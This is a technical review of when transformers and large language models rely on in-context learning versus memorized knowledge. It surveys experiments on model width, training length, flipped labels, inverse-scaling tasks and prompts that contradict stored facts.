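The finding that width favours memorization probably doesn't come from stopping the wide transformer too early. At the baseline width, the generalizing solution appeared after about 600 steps, and the transformer with an embedding width of 256 still trained for roughly 6,700 steps. Shorter training also usually leaves less time for memorization to replace generalization.

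Their explanation for the results of Kirsch and colleagues is less certain. Small networks might be slow to generalize, or they might be unable to generalize well, as the two-block transformer's reliance on ratio matching suggests. Only training the small networks for much longer could show which is true.

This choice doesn't explain the main conflict, since both sides compared transformers over similar numbers of steps. At equal compute, the wider transformers in the image experiments would have trained for fewer steps and had less time to lose ICL, so their advantage would probably have been larger.

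### Regularization and other training settings

Regularization affects the balance. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, the base transformer's task-diversity threshold fell, as it also does in a smaller network. However, predictions above the threshold moved further from ridge regression, so the model began to generalize with fewer tasks but did so less accurately.

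In modular arithmetic experiments by He et al., a six-block transformer showed transience, losing its ability to solve new tasks, despite a strong weight decay of 2.0. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay on two-block transformers and reused those values for deeper ones, so some of the difference between depths could come from tuning.

Barron and White retrained all four transformers with the same weight decay and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and the pattern didn't change. The six-layer transformer still had a learning rate a thousand times lower than that of the three one-layer transformers, but those three shared a rate, and only the narrowest solved the missing problems.

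Experiments can also get quite different results from transformers of the same size because other settings differ. When Park and colleagues replaced their usual method of encoding positions with position vectors that the transformer learns during training, the number of chains at which the generalizing solution appeared rose from 64 to 256. They suspect that learned positions make it harder to form the attention pattern that compares neighbouring states.

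These results suggest that regularization and other settings help explain why thresholds differ between experiments. They don't show that these settings reverse the effect of size.

### Whether memorizing lowers the training loss

Memorization is unlikely to replace in-context learning unless it lowers the training loss, and how much it does so varies between these experiments. With Markov chains, memorizing always helps, because the model can only estimate the exact probabilities from the prompt.

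In modular arithmetic, two suitable examples determine a and b exactly. One example is usually consistent with 29 of the 841 possible tasks, but with only about nine of the 256 memorized tasks. Memorizing therefore helps with the second answer, but from the third answer onwards a perfect generalizer would nearly always be right too. Trained transformers generalize less perfectly, so memorization helps them more. The two-block transformer's accuracy on training tasks fell sharply as it learned to solve new ones.

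If a larger network generalizes more accurately, memorization improves its predictions less, so ICL could last longer. This would explain the improvement from two to four blocks, but not the loss of generalization at six.

It could also explain the image results if wider transformers matched different drawings of a character more precisely. The evidence that they do is weak, because greater width didn't consistently help when Singh and colleagues trained models on data that allowed only ICL. A lower loss also isn't enough to cause memorization, as the regression transformers above the task-diversity threshold show.

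### An experiment to separate the explanations

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several settings, could separate these explanations. It would need to widen the residual stream without adding parameters. Each block has about 4da + 2dh parameters, where d is the embedding width, a is the combined width of the attention heads and h is the feed-forward width. Four networks would be enough to start:

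- Baseline: d = 64, a = 64, h = 256, with 49,152 parameters per block.
- Wider feed-forward layers: d = 64, a = 64, h = 1,024, with 147,456.
- Wider residual stream: d = 256, a = 16, h = 64, with 49,152.
- Wider throughout: d = 256, a = 256, h = 1,024, with 786,432.

If room in the residual stream protects ICL, the third network should keep it longer than the baseline. If extra parameters cause memorization, the second and fourth should memorize sooner, and the third should behave much like the baseline. However, the third network also has smaller attention keys and values, and therefore a smaller state, which could be the reason if it lost ICL sooner.

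Researchers would train each network on labelled items and on Markov chains, with and without weight decay, and with a small or large advantage for memorizing. They could set this advantage for items by putting either an exact copy of the query or a different drawing in the prompt, and for chains by changing the sequence length. This makes 32 combinations, or 160 runs with five random seeds each, for every number of items or chains.

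Saving the networks throughout training would allow comparisons at equal steps and at equal compute without extra runs. If the type of data explains the conflict, the network that is wider throughout should keep in-context learning (ICL) longer with items but lose it sooner with chains. If the choice of test explains it, the same saved network should appear to retain ICL on the usual test but not when the labels are swapped.

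The researchers would have to tune the learning rate separately for each network. They would also have to keep training well past the point where in-context learning peaks, which could take tens of millions of steps with labelled images.

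## Whether in-context learning fades in large language models trained for longer

If memorization eventually replaces in-context learning (ICL) in small transformers, the same could happen in a language model trained on trillions of tokens. How close such a model could come to memorizing its training data depends first on how much information it can store.

### A storage budget

Marin, an open project that publishes its training notes along with its models, released Marin 8B in 2025. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12.75 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 tokens per parameter.

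- Capacity: 8 billion parameters × 2 to 3.6 bits = 16 to 29 billion bits
- Training text: 12.75 trillion tokens × 2.9 bits = 37 trillion bits

The capacity figure uses the bits per parameter that researchers measured on random data. The 2.9 bits per token are a loss of 2 nats converted to bits. This is the average amount of information per token that the model can't predict from earlier text and would have to store to reproduce the text exactly.

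The loss of 2 nats is an assumption. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports a final loss of about 2.58 for a model with 1.67 billion parameters trained on 37 billion tokens, and a larger model trained on more data should reach a lower loss.

On these figures, the text contains 1,300 to 2,300 times as much information as Marin 8B can store, so the model could have memorized less than 0.1% of it word for word. If the assumed loss were halved, the text would still contain more than 600 times as much information as the model can store. Marin's training data repeats some sources, so the amount of distinct text is somewhat smaller.

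The ratio of text to capacity varies widely between models. It is only 23 to 41 for the model in *Copy First, Translate Later*. Marin's later 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio is about 160 to 290 at the same assumed loss.

These budgets don't limit how many tasks a model can store in the same way that they limit how much text it can store, because a model can learn a task from thousands of documents without keeping any of them. A budget of 16 billion bits would hold 1.6 million tasks if each took 10,000 bits to describe, or 16,000 if each took a million. Nobody knows how many tasks web text contains or how many bits each one needs. Tasks also overlap, since translating and summarizing French both require knowing French.

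Nobody can apply Cagnetta and Christensen's DK/T formula to web text either, because D is the number of topics, which isn't known for web text. Marin 8B can't have memorized its documents, but it could still have moved a long way toward the memorizing solution.

### What favours memorization and what favours ICL

Longer training repeats each common fact more often, which makes a model's stored answers more accurate. Larger models have more room for those answers, and they also memorized faster in Song and Ye's experiments. Longer training and larger size should therefore both favour memorization over in-context learning.

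Language also has features that the small experiments mostly lack. Many words and facts are rare, so a model may see them only a few times even in trillions of tokens. New documents also bring new topics and tasks. If the number of topics and tasks grows as fast as the number of documents, further training doesn't bring the model closer to memorizing them all.

Facts that hold in only one document are probably the strongest reason for ICL to last. A program has its own variable names, a contract defines its own terms, and a novel has its own characters. A model has to use the earlier parts of these documents to predict the later parts. Memorizing facts about one novel's characters doesn't help with the next novel, whereas the labels in the image experiments were fixed, so a model could reuse the ones it had memorized.

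*Contrast Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that models also learn ICL when related examples recur in the same context, and adds that the examples have to differ from each other. Otherwise, a model may just copy whatever label it sees.

The start of a document has the opposite effect. The model has no useful context yet and can only use its weights, so training always rewards in-weights learning (IWL) to some extent.

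If Turnbull and Simon's account of transience extends from linear regression to language, a model could keep in-context learning for a long time because it is still far from fitting its data. However, it may have fitted some tasks much more closely than others.

### A condition for losing ICL

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* sets out a model in which a gate chooses between two predictors:

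prediction = α × (in-weights prediction) + (1 − α) × (in-context prediction)

The in-weights predictor uses only the query and stores an answer for it. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate α can differ for each input and favours the predictor with the lower expected error on that input. Ordinary gradient-based training can provably learn a gate that does nearly as well as the best choice in hindsight.

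With C possible labels, the extra loss of a stored answer after n appearances of the query is roughly

(C − 1) / 2 × ln(n) / n

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. More training can't bring the in-context predictor's loss below a certain minimum, because the predictor always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. In-context learning therefore fades if in-weights learning ends up more accurate, and otherwise it can last.

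Take 10 possible labels and a prompt with eight examples, four of them irrelevant. The correct answer is the usual label 99.9% of the time. With the settings the researchers use to illustrate their bounds, the in-context predictor's loss is at least 0.127 nats. The in-weights predictor's loss, including 0.01 nats from the unpredictable labels, is:

- about 0.22 nats after 100 appearances
- about 0.13 nats after 200
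- about 0.04 nats after 1,000

The gate should switch to the stored answer by the time an item has appeared about 200 times. Common items reach that number early in training, but rare ones may never reach it.

An experiment with Omniglot characters shows this difference. The researchers made 20 characters common, accounting for 90% of the queries, and left the other 1,603 rare. A rare character took 100,000 training steps to appear as the query about 200 times, while a common one took about 200 steps. The transformer never showed ICL on the common characters, but it learned ICL on the rare ones and later lost it.

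A language model could likewise stop using the prompt for common facts and keep using it for rare ones. A test that averages over both might then show little change.

The condition doesn't explain every result. When the researchers added heavy noise to the Omniglot images, a transformer trained only for in-weight learning never became more accurate than one trained only for in-context learning (ICL). But the ordinary transformer still lost ICL as its training set grew.

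### When a prompt stays more reliable than memory

The same work shows why facts from a single document can keep in-context learning from fading. Suppose an item has its usual label 90% of the time and the opposite label otherwise, and the prompt includes one labeled example of it.

- If the labels in the prompt and the answer vary independently, copying fails when exactly one of them is unusual. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A model that always gives the usual label is wrong only 10% of the time, so IWL wins.
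- If the prompt and the answer always share the same label, copying is never wrong. The stored label is still wrong 10% of the time, however long training lasts, so ICL wins.

A document that consistently uses a word in a sense specific to that document resembles the second case. Web text contains both kinds of variation in unknown proportions, so the theory doesn't predict whether ICL will increase or decrease overall.

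### Fine-tuning a language model to memorize

The researchers also tested whether memorization can override the prompt in a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eight questions about where a person lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn and Kingston, and four used invented ones. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it correctly answered all four with real names and cities, but only two of the four with invented ones.

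They then put a contradictory statement before each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice (including Kingston for Kaitlyn), and twice produced a new word that looked like a garbled Kjheergg.

Memorized answers also became more likely even when the model still followed the prompt. For Liz, whose memorized city was London, the log-probability of London rose from −24.7 to −18.3, making it about 600 times as likely but still extremely unlikely.

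The effect depended on the wording. The fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt when the city in it was Toronto, but gave London in all but one case when the researchers named England instead.

Memorizing an answer can therefore weaken a language model's use of the prompt for the same question. The experiment is weak evidence for a general loss of ICL, because it used only eight questions and tested the same people whose cities the model had just learned. Fine-tuning on a few questions without context also differs greatly from longer pretraining, where most of the text has context. Fine-tuning a second model on unrelated questions would help show whether the change came from memorizing these cities or would follow any training on short answers.

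### Copying in the Pythia models

Researchers can look for fading directly by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The checkpoint studies described here found no lasting decline in ICL during language model pretraining.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. In the simplest test, the prompt contained a sequence of random tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again. The model had to give the target. Because the tokens were random, the model couldn't have memorized the answer.

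With sequences of ten tokens, every model with at least 410 million parameters got more than 98% right at the end of training. The 160-million-parameter model got 52%, and smaller ones got less than 5%. The 410-million-parameter model had seen about 730 tokens per parameter by then, compared with 25 for the largest model, so training it heavily for its size hadn't removed its ability to copy.

The models were less accurate on rare tokens. Niu and colleagues couldn't easily count every token in the training data, so they estimated how common each token was from its position in the tokenizer's list, since tokenizers usually add common tokens first. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens was largest at about 1,000 steps, when copying first appeared. It shrank until about step 20,000 and then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 86% of training. The gap was similar across model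 sizes.

By contrast, accuracy on harder tasks, such as translating single words from examples, kept improving late in training and was higher in larger models. Translation also requires vocabulary stored in the weights, so this improvement doesn't come from in-context learning alone.

On a task about swapped capitals, accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend. For example, the prompt stated that Canada and Germany had swapped capitals and that Canada's was now Berlin, and the model had to name Ottawa as Germany's. This is closer to a conflict between prompt and memory, but the model also has to recall that Ottawa is Canada's real capital. Accuracy could therefore drop because the model fails to follow the prompt or because it fails to recall Ottawa.

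Larger models didn't always do better on a harder copying task, in which different random tokens interrupted each copy of the sequence. With 20-token sequences and ten-token interruptions, accuracy was 73% for the model with 2.8 billion parameters, 50% for 6.9 billion and 65% for 12 billion. All three had trained on the same number of tokens. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the larger models had done better earlier.

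For each task, Niu and colleagues also counted the directions in the residual stream at the largest model's last layer that could individually give the correct answer a score above a set threshold. The count peaked at about 20,000 steps and then gradually fell, without reaching zero. Copying didn't get worse meanwhile, so the model may have learned to represent the answer in fewer directions. If so, ICL would need less room in the residual stream as training continues, and competition for that room would matter less. But the measurement covers only the last layer, and ICL and stored knowledge could still compete in earlier ones.

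### A score that covers only early training

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured ICL in ordinary text. Their ICL score is

average loss on tokens 40 to 60 − average loss on tokens 450 to 550

A positive score means the model predicts better when it has more context. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the score rose most sharply between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, about when induction heads appeared.

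These scores stop at 10 billion tokens, about 3% of Pythia's training, so they can't show whether ICL fades later. The paper's title refers to a decline in how well the models' predictions match human reading times.

In a longer run, the score could also fall without the model losing ICL. Suppose the early loss falls from 4.0 to 3.5 nats and the later loss from 3.0 to 2.8. The score drops from 1.0 to 0.7, although the model predicts better at both positions. The model may just have stored more knowledge that helps when there is little context.

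### Training runs beyond a trillion tokens

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the longest runs. It followed 17 training runs of language models, some past 3 trillion tokens. The tests used small invented languages in which each prompt defines four word endings. For example, "big" might take the ending -or, "one" -um and "many" -nak. Given that *zud* becomes *zud-or-um* for "big one", the model has to give the form of *wug* for "big many". The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the most similar example answers *wug-or-um*.

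The researchers compared the probabilities of four possible forms, so chance accuracy was 25%. Seven runs rose above chance and finished above it. OLMo-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, rose above chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens. It began to write the correct form without being given choices, defined as success on 15% of prompts, only at about 3.6 trillion tokens. On this task, ICL was still improving after more than ten times as many tokens as Pythia was trained on.

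Marin 8B was already above chance at its first public checkpoint, after 2.7 trillion tokens. By the end of training, another 10 trillion tokens later, it ranked the correct form first on 88% of prompts.

Before accuracy rose, the models' answers had begun to depend more on the requested word, such as "many", than on the ending in the closest example. Yang and colleagues measured this by blocking the model's attention to the word and to the ending in turn. But OLMo-2-13B briefly went back to depending more on the example, and in SmolLM3-3B the example's influence grew again late in training. SmolLM3-3B still ranked the correct form first on 85% of prompts at the end, so it hadn't lost the ability.

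The other ten runs ended below chance, mostly because the models preferred the copied form. Copying the wrong example uses the prompt poorly, but it isn't memorization, because the endings changed with every prompt. Size didn't explain the difference between models. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, gave the correct form.

Long training also didn't prevent a model from learning a new way to use its prompt. Yang and colleagues took a checkpoint of SmolLM2-360M that had already seen 2.5 trillion tokens, or 7,000 per parameter, and continued training with 3% of the text replaced by documents that defined word endings and then used them. After 50 million more tokens, the model's answers depended more on the requested word than on the closest example. By the end of the experiment, after about a billion tokens, the model wrote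 the correct form on most prompts. In larger models trained on similar documents, however, the gain didn't carry over to other tests of combining rules.

### Changes in the training data

The choice of training data can affect ICL late in training even if the model memorizes nothing more. In short trials, the Marin team replaced some web text with sources such as research papers and Wikipedia. The model predicted text like these sources better but did worse on tasks. The team believes these sources contain fewer passages, such as multiple-choice questions, that teach a model to learn from examples. Performance improved when the team used FLAN, a dataset designed to teach this ability, for half of the replacement text.

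Marin 8B's training had five phases with different data, learning rates or batch sizes, which makes a decline in in-context learning (ICL) between two checkpoints difficult to interpret. If ICL had weakened after 3.8 trillion tokens, for example, the cause could have been the new data or the falling learning rate that began at that point.

### Tests with no stored answer

Models have no stored answers for random copying or invented endings, so these tests don't show whether a model would still follow its prompt when its weights also supply an answer. A language model's in-context learning could decline for common facts without these tests detecting it. In the image experiments, only the swapped-label test revealed such a decline.

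Singh and colleagues used LLaMA's token vectors in their experiments, but they didn't test a language model. Niu and colleagues used a capitals task that mixes in-context learning with recall.

Part of Marin 8B's training run is suitable for a better test. From shortly after 4.8 trillion tokens until 11.1 trillion, the team kept the learning rate and data mixture constant and saved the model every 20,000 steps. Researchers could give each saved model prompts that contradict facts it has memorized, and group those facts by how often they occur in the training data. If the gating model applies to language, the language model should stop following the prompt for common facts before rare ones. A separate test with invented facts would show whether the model had lost the ability to use the prompt or only relied on it less.

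## Whether larger language models follow the prompt or stored knowledge

Researchers can also compare trained language models of different sizes by giving them prompts that contradict what they learned. In such tests, larger models more often followed examples with reversed labels, but they also more often completed a famous saying from memory when the prompt asked for a different ending.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

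The best-known comparison comes from Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They used seven text-classification datasets, including one of film reviews that are either positive or negative. Each prompt normally contained 16 labelled examples per class and then a new text for the model to label. The researchers changed the labels in two ways:

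- Flipped labels: a positive review had the label "negative", and the reverse. The researchers still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that is normally right 90% of the time would score 10% if it followed the flipped labels perfectly. Guessing gives 50%.
- Arbitrary labels: words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, so only the examples could show which word went with which class.

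"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" (Wei et al., 2023) tested GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM on prompts whose examples had flipped labels, such as "negative" for a positive review. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below chance. Flipping the labels had little effect on small models, which rarely scored that low. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the lowest PaLM score was 31%. The larger models followed the flipped labels even though they presumably know the usual meaning of "positive" at least as well as small models do.

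Larger models also lost less accuracy when the labels were arbitrary. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better.

The results with arbitrary labels show that some models ignore flipped labels even though they can learn from examples. On film reviews, the medium-sized text-curie-001 did 74 percentage points better at learning arbitrary labels than at following flipped ones. It could learn a new label from the prompt, but it kept to the usual meaning when the label already had one.

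*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that small models can rely too much on labels in the prompt. Liu gave models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when one of the eight labels was "dog", but never when all eight were "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt.

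Small models therefore don't ignore labels. But copying a label that all the examples share is easier than applying a reversed rule, because the reversed rule also requires telling the two classes apart.

### Differences between model families

Size alone didn't determine which models followed the flipped labels. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, dropped to chance accuracy but not below it. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore call all the GPT-3 models "small", which makes their conclusion about size partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. The three PaLM models give the clearest evidence because they differed in size but not in training data or procedure.

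Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, also changed the results. None of the three sizes of Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored below chance with flipped labels. But with arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size. Instruction tuning apparently made new labels easier to learn and familiar ones harder to override. A researcher who ran only the flipped-label test might conclude that instruction tuning had damaged in-context learning (ICL).

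Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on two sets of film reviews was above 90% without examples, but fell to 48.4% and 47.4% when the prompt included eight examples with flipped labels. The model no longer applied the usual meaning of the labels, but it had not adopted the reversed meaning either.

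Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in the prompt can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. He bases this partly on an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

His prompts also made flipping harder. They contained at most eight examples, compared with 32 in the standard two-class prompts of Jerry Wei and colleagues, and began with an ordinary instruction to classify the review, which the examples contradicted. Accuracy on the reviews fell much further with eight examples than with one, so more examples might have pushed it below chance.

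The number of examples matters in ordinary tasks too. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that ICL is learning in the mathematical sense but generalizes to unseen tasks only to a limited extent. In his large-scale evaluation, model choice and prompt style affected accuracy less as the number of examples grew. Differences between models given few examples may therefore reflect how many examples each model needs, rather than whether it can learn the task.

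Adding more examples to the prompt may not remove all of a model's preferences from pretraining. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that language models almost always used the labels in the prompt and could learn truly new tasks, but struggled to fully overcome these preferences.

### More features and more noise

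In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attribute the effect of size to how many features a model uses. A small model uses only the most important features, while a large model also uses less important ones, which help if they are relevant and add noise if they are not.

They derived this for a network with a single linear attention layer, trained on linear regression. Its size is the rank r of the attention weights, meaning the number of directions in the input that it can use. The best network of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most. After training on long prompts, its error on a new prompt with M examples is roughly:

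error ≈ R + [(r + 1) × S + r × (R + σ²)] / M

- S is the strength of the signal in the directions the network uses.
- R is the strength of the signal in the directions it ignores.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels.

A higher rank lowers R, but every extra direction also lets in noise.

For example, take 16 examples and a task with a signal of 1 in the first four directions and 0.5 in the next four. (These numbers are invented.)

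| Label noise σ² | Error at rank 4 | Error at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

The larger network is better with clean labels and worse with noisy ones.

Shi and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a network with several attention heads, when the label depends on whether two hidden features agree. If 4 of 64 features are important, a network with 6 heads can cover those 4, while one with 14 heads covers all 64. The smaller network picks up three sevenths as much noise as the larger one.

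The researchers also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, with 16 examples per prompt. The larger models were more accurate when the labels were correct but lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the input, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both.

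The theory fits random errors in the labels better than a complete reversal. If every label is flipped, the examples still follow a consistent rule and contain no extra noise. In the regression network, the prediction is proportional to the labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction at every rank. In the network with several heads, the heads come in pairs with opposite weights, and reversing all the labels leaves the prediction unchanged, however many heads there are. Neither network reproduces the language-model result, in which large models reversed their answers and small ones didn't. The theory also doesn't include the usual meanings of labels, which the prompt would have to override.

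Some of the 2023 results also conflict with the idea that large models are more easily distracted. Jerry Wei and colleagues used prompts with arbitrary labels and replaced words in the input with other words. Small models fell to chance when 25% to 50% of the words had changed, but large ones usually did so only at 75% to 100%. The researchers replaced a given word the same way throughout a prompt, so a large model may have worked out some of the replacements.

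In another test, the examples and the final review came from different datasets. text-ada-001's accuracy on one dataset fell from 80% to 44% when the examples came from the other, while text-davinci-001's fell only from 93% to 92%.

### Memorized text against instructions

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected tasks on which larger models do worse. They ran a public contest that drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. Three of the winning tasks set memorized text or a familiar meaning against the prompt:

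- Memo Trap asks for an unusual ending to a well-known saying. For example, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If π now means 462, its first digit is 4.
- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes.

Most model families did steadily worse on Memo Trap as they grew, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The largest model in each family did worse than the smallest on Redefine. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. By "larger" they mean trained with more compute, which can come from more parameters or more data, so their trends don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

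*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar problem in Python code. Each prompt began by swapping two built-in functions, such as "len" and "print". Large models still used the usual function names, even though the swap had made them wrong.

Some of these trends changed direction in still larger models. Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest tasks on PaLM. Chance is 50% on all three tasks below, and the last three rows show the results after the researchers added a worked example to the prompt:

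| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Memo Trap, example added | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Redefine, example added | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Resisting Correction, example added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

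Jason Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are good enough to do an easier but wrong task, such as reciting a memorized saying, while the largest models can ignore that task and do the right one. They didn't test this explanation.

The U-shape also depends on the smallest model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three. Among the three with equal training data, accuracy on Resisting Correction rose with size, and accuracy on Memo Trap was higher at 540 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Only accuracy on Redefine kept falling, and a single example in the prompt removed that decline.

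Larger PaLM models were better than smaller ones at following flipped labels but worse at following a new definition. The number of examples may explain the difference, since the flipped-label prompts usually contained 32 and the original Redefine prompts had none.

### Illustrative example: a stronger habit and faster learning

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a small model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a label's usual meaning, and each contrary example divides the odds by 1.05. A large model starts at 100 to 1, but each contrary example halves its odds.

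- With no examples, the large model is more likely to keep the usual meaning.
- After seven examples, its odds are 100 / 128, or about 0.8 to 1, so it now favours the new meaning. The small model's odds are still about 7 to 1 for the usual one.
- After 32 examples, the small model's odds are about 2 to 1 and it still hasn't switched.

A larger model can therefore have stronger stored knowledge and learn more from its prompt. The amount of evidence in the prompt determines which of the two a test detects.

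### Newer tests of unusual rules

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with rules from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players rearrange words to change the rules. For example, "Wall is You" means that the player controls the wall. The researchers took the probability a model gave to the move that fits the rule and subtracted the probability it gave to the move that fits ordinary expectations. A negative result means the model gave the second move a higher probability.

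Llama-3-70B scored −0.18 when the rules were in ordinary language, following unusual rules less than the 8-billion-parameter version did, but it scored +0.29 when the rules were in code. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore use unusual rules, even though it failed to when they were in ordinary language. Code doesn't always help, though. It didn't help with the swapped Python functions, perhaps because their names already had a strong usual meaning.

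Reasoning before answering may also help. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM model reached 82.5% accuracy on Memo Trap when Jason Wei and colleagues gave it a worked example with step-by-step reasoning. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude models became less accurate on simple counting questions as they reasoned for longer, especially when the prompt contained several distracting maths puzzles. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfectly accurate. This comparison varied reasoning length, not model size.

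### Prompts that contradict stored facts

The capitals tests in the checkpoint studies mixed following the prompt with recalling a fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) separated the two by extending a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which the prompt makes a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital of Poland. They also checked whether each model gave the true answer when nothing in the prompt contradicted it.

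They tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on six kinds of fact. Overall, larger models gave the memorized answer more often:

| Kind of fact | Memorized answers, average | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
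| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the share of memorized answers always rose with size.

Part of this trend reflects which facts the models had memorized. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors even when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no memorized answer. Most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name the capitals and official languages, and for these facts the correlation with size was much weaker but still positive. Memorization of the facts therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

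Qwen3 models were also trained on about 120 times as many tokens as Pythia models (about 36 trillion versus 300 billion). But size had its strongest effect within the Qwen3 family, so differences in data between families can't be the only cause.

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, changed the results in different directions. For capitals, it lowered the share of memorized answers by 10 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. The share was 14 points lower in the Reasoning version, which has the same base models.

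Well-known facts are usually harder to override. In 17 of the 31 models, the model was clearly more likely to answer with the memorized capital for countries that people mention often. This resembles the gating model's prediction that a network stops using the prompt first for common items. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect, perhaps because they had seen enough text to learn even the rarer countries' capitals well.

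*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in cases where both the prompt and the stored answer could affect the response, for example because the model had already stated its own answer. The models tended to follow the prompt less often when they were more certain of the stored answer. Llama followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% of the time for those it was most certain of.

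### Wording and context

The form of the prompt can matter more than the size of the model. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their question with a sentence beginning "Of course", the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that gave the memorized capital changed by 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement in the prompt and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it in many of the newer models. All 31 models were more likely to follow the false statement when a coherent passage supported it.

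Other studies report similar effects:

- *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models with long contexts relied more on stored knowledge as the context grew, if the two disagreed.
- *Task Matters* (2025) found that a conflict has little effect on tasks that need little knowledge but does considerable harm on tasks that need a lot.

A comparison of model sizes that uses one wording and one kind of task may therefore not hold for others.

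### Shrinking a model

Testing recall and ICL separately keeps the results from depending on which source a model prefers. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin et al., 2023) tested them this way by pruning (removing some of the weights from) six language models with up to 33 billion parameters. Removing more than 30% of the weights damaged the models' recall of facts, while ICL withstood the removal of 60% to 70%. At higher levels of pruning, the models could still answer questions if the prompt contained the evidence they needed.

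Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern, so recall seems to need more parameters than ICL does. This agrees with the Pythia results, where a 410-million-parameter model could already copy random sequences almost perfectly. In Barron and White's arithmetic experiments, the smallest transformer generalized best but recalled few capital cities.

However, some ways of using the prompt require a larger model. On the sentence-pair task with arbitrary labels, only the largest PaLM model did well. The tasks that models can still do after pruning may simply be easier.

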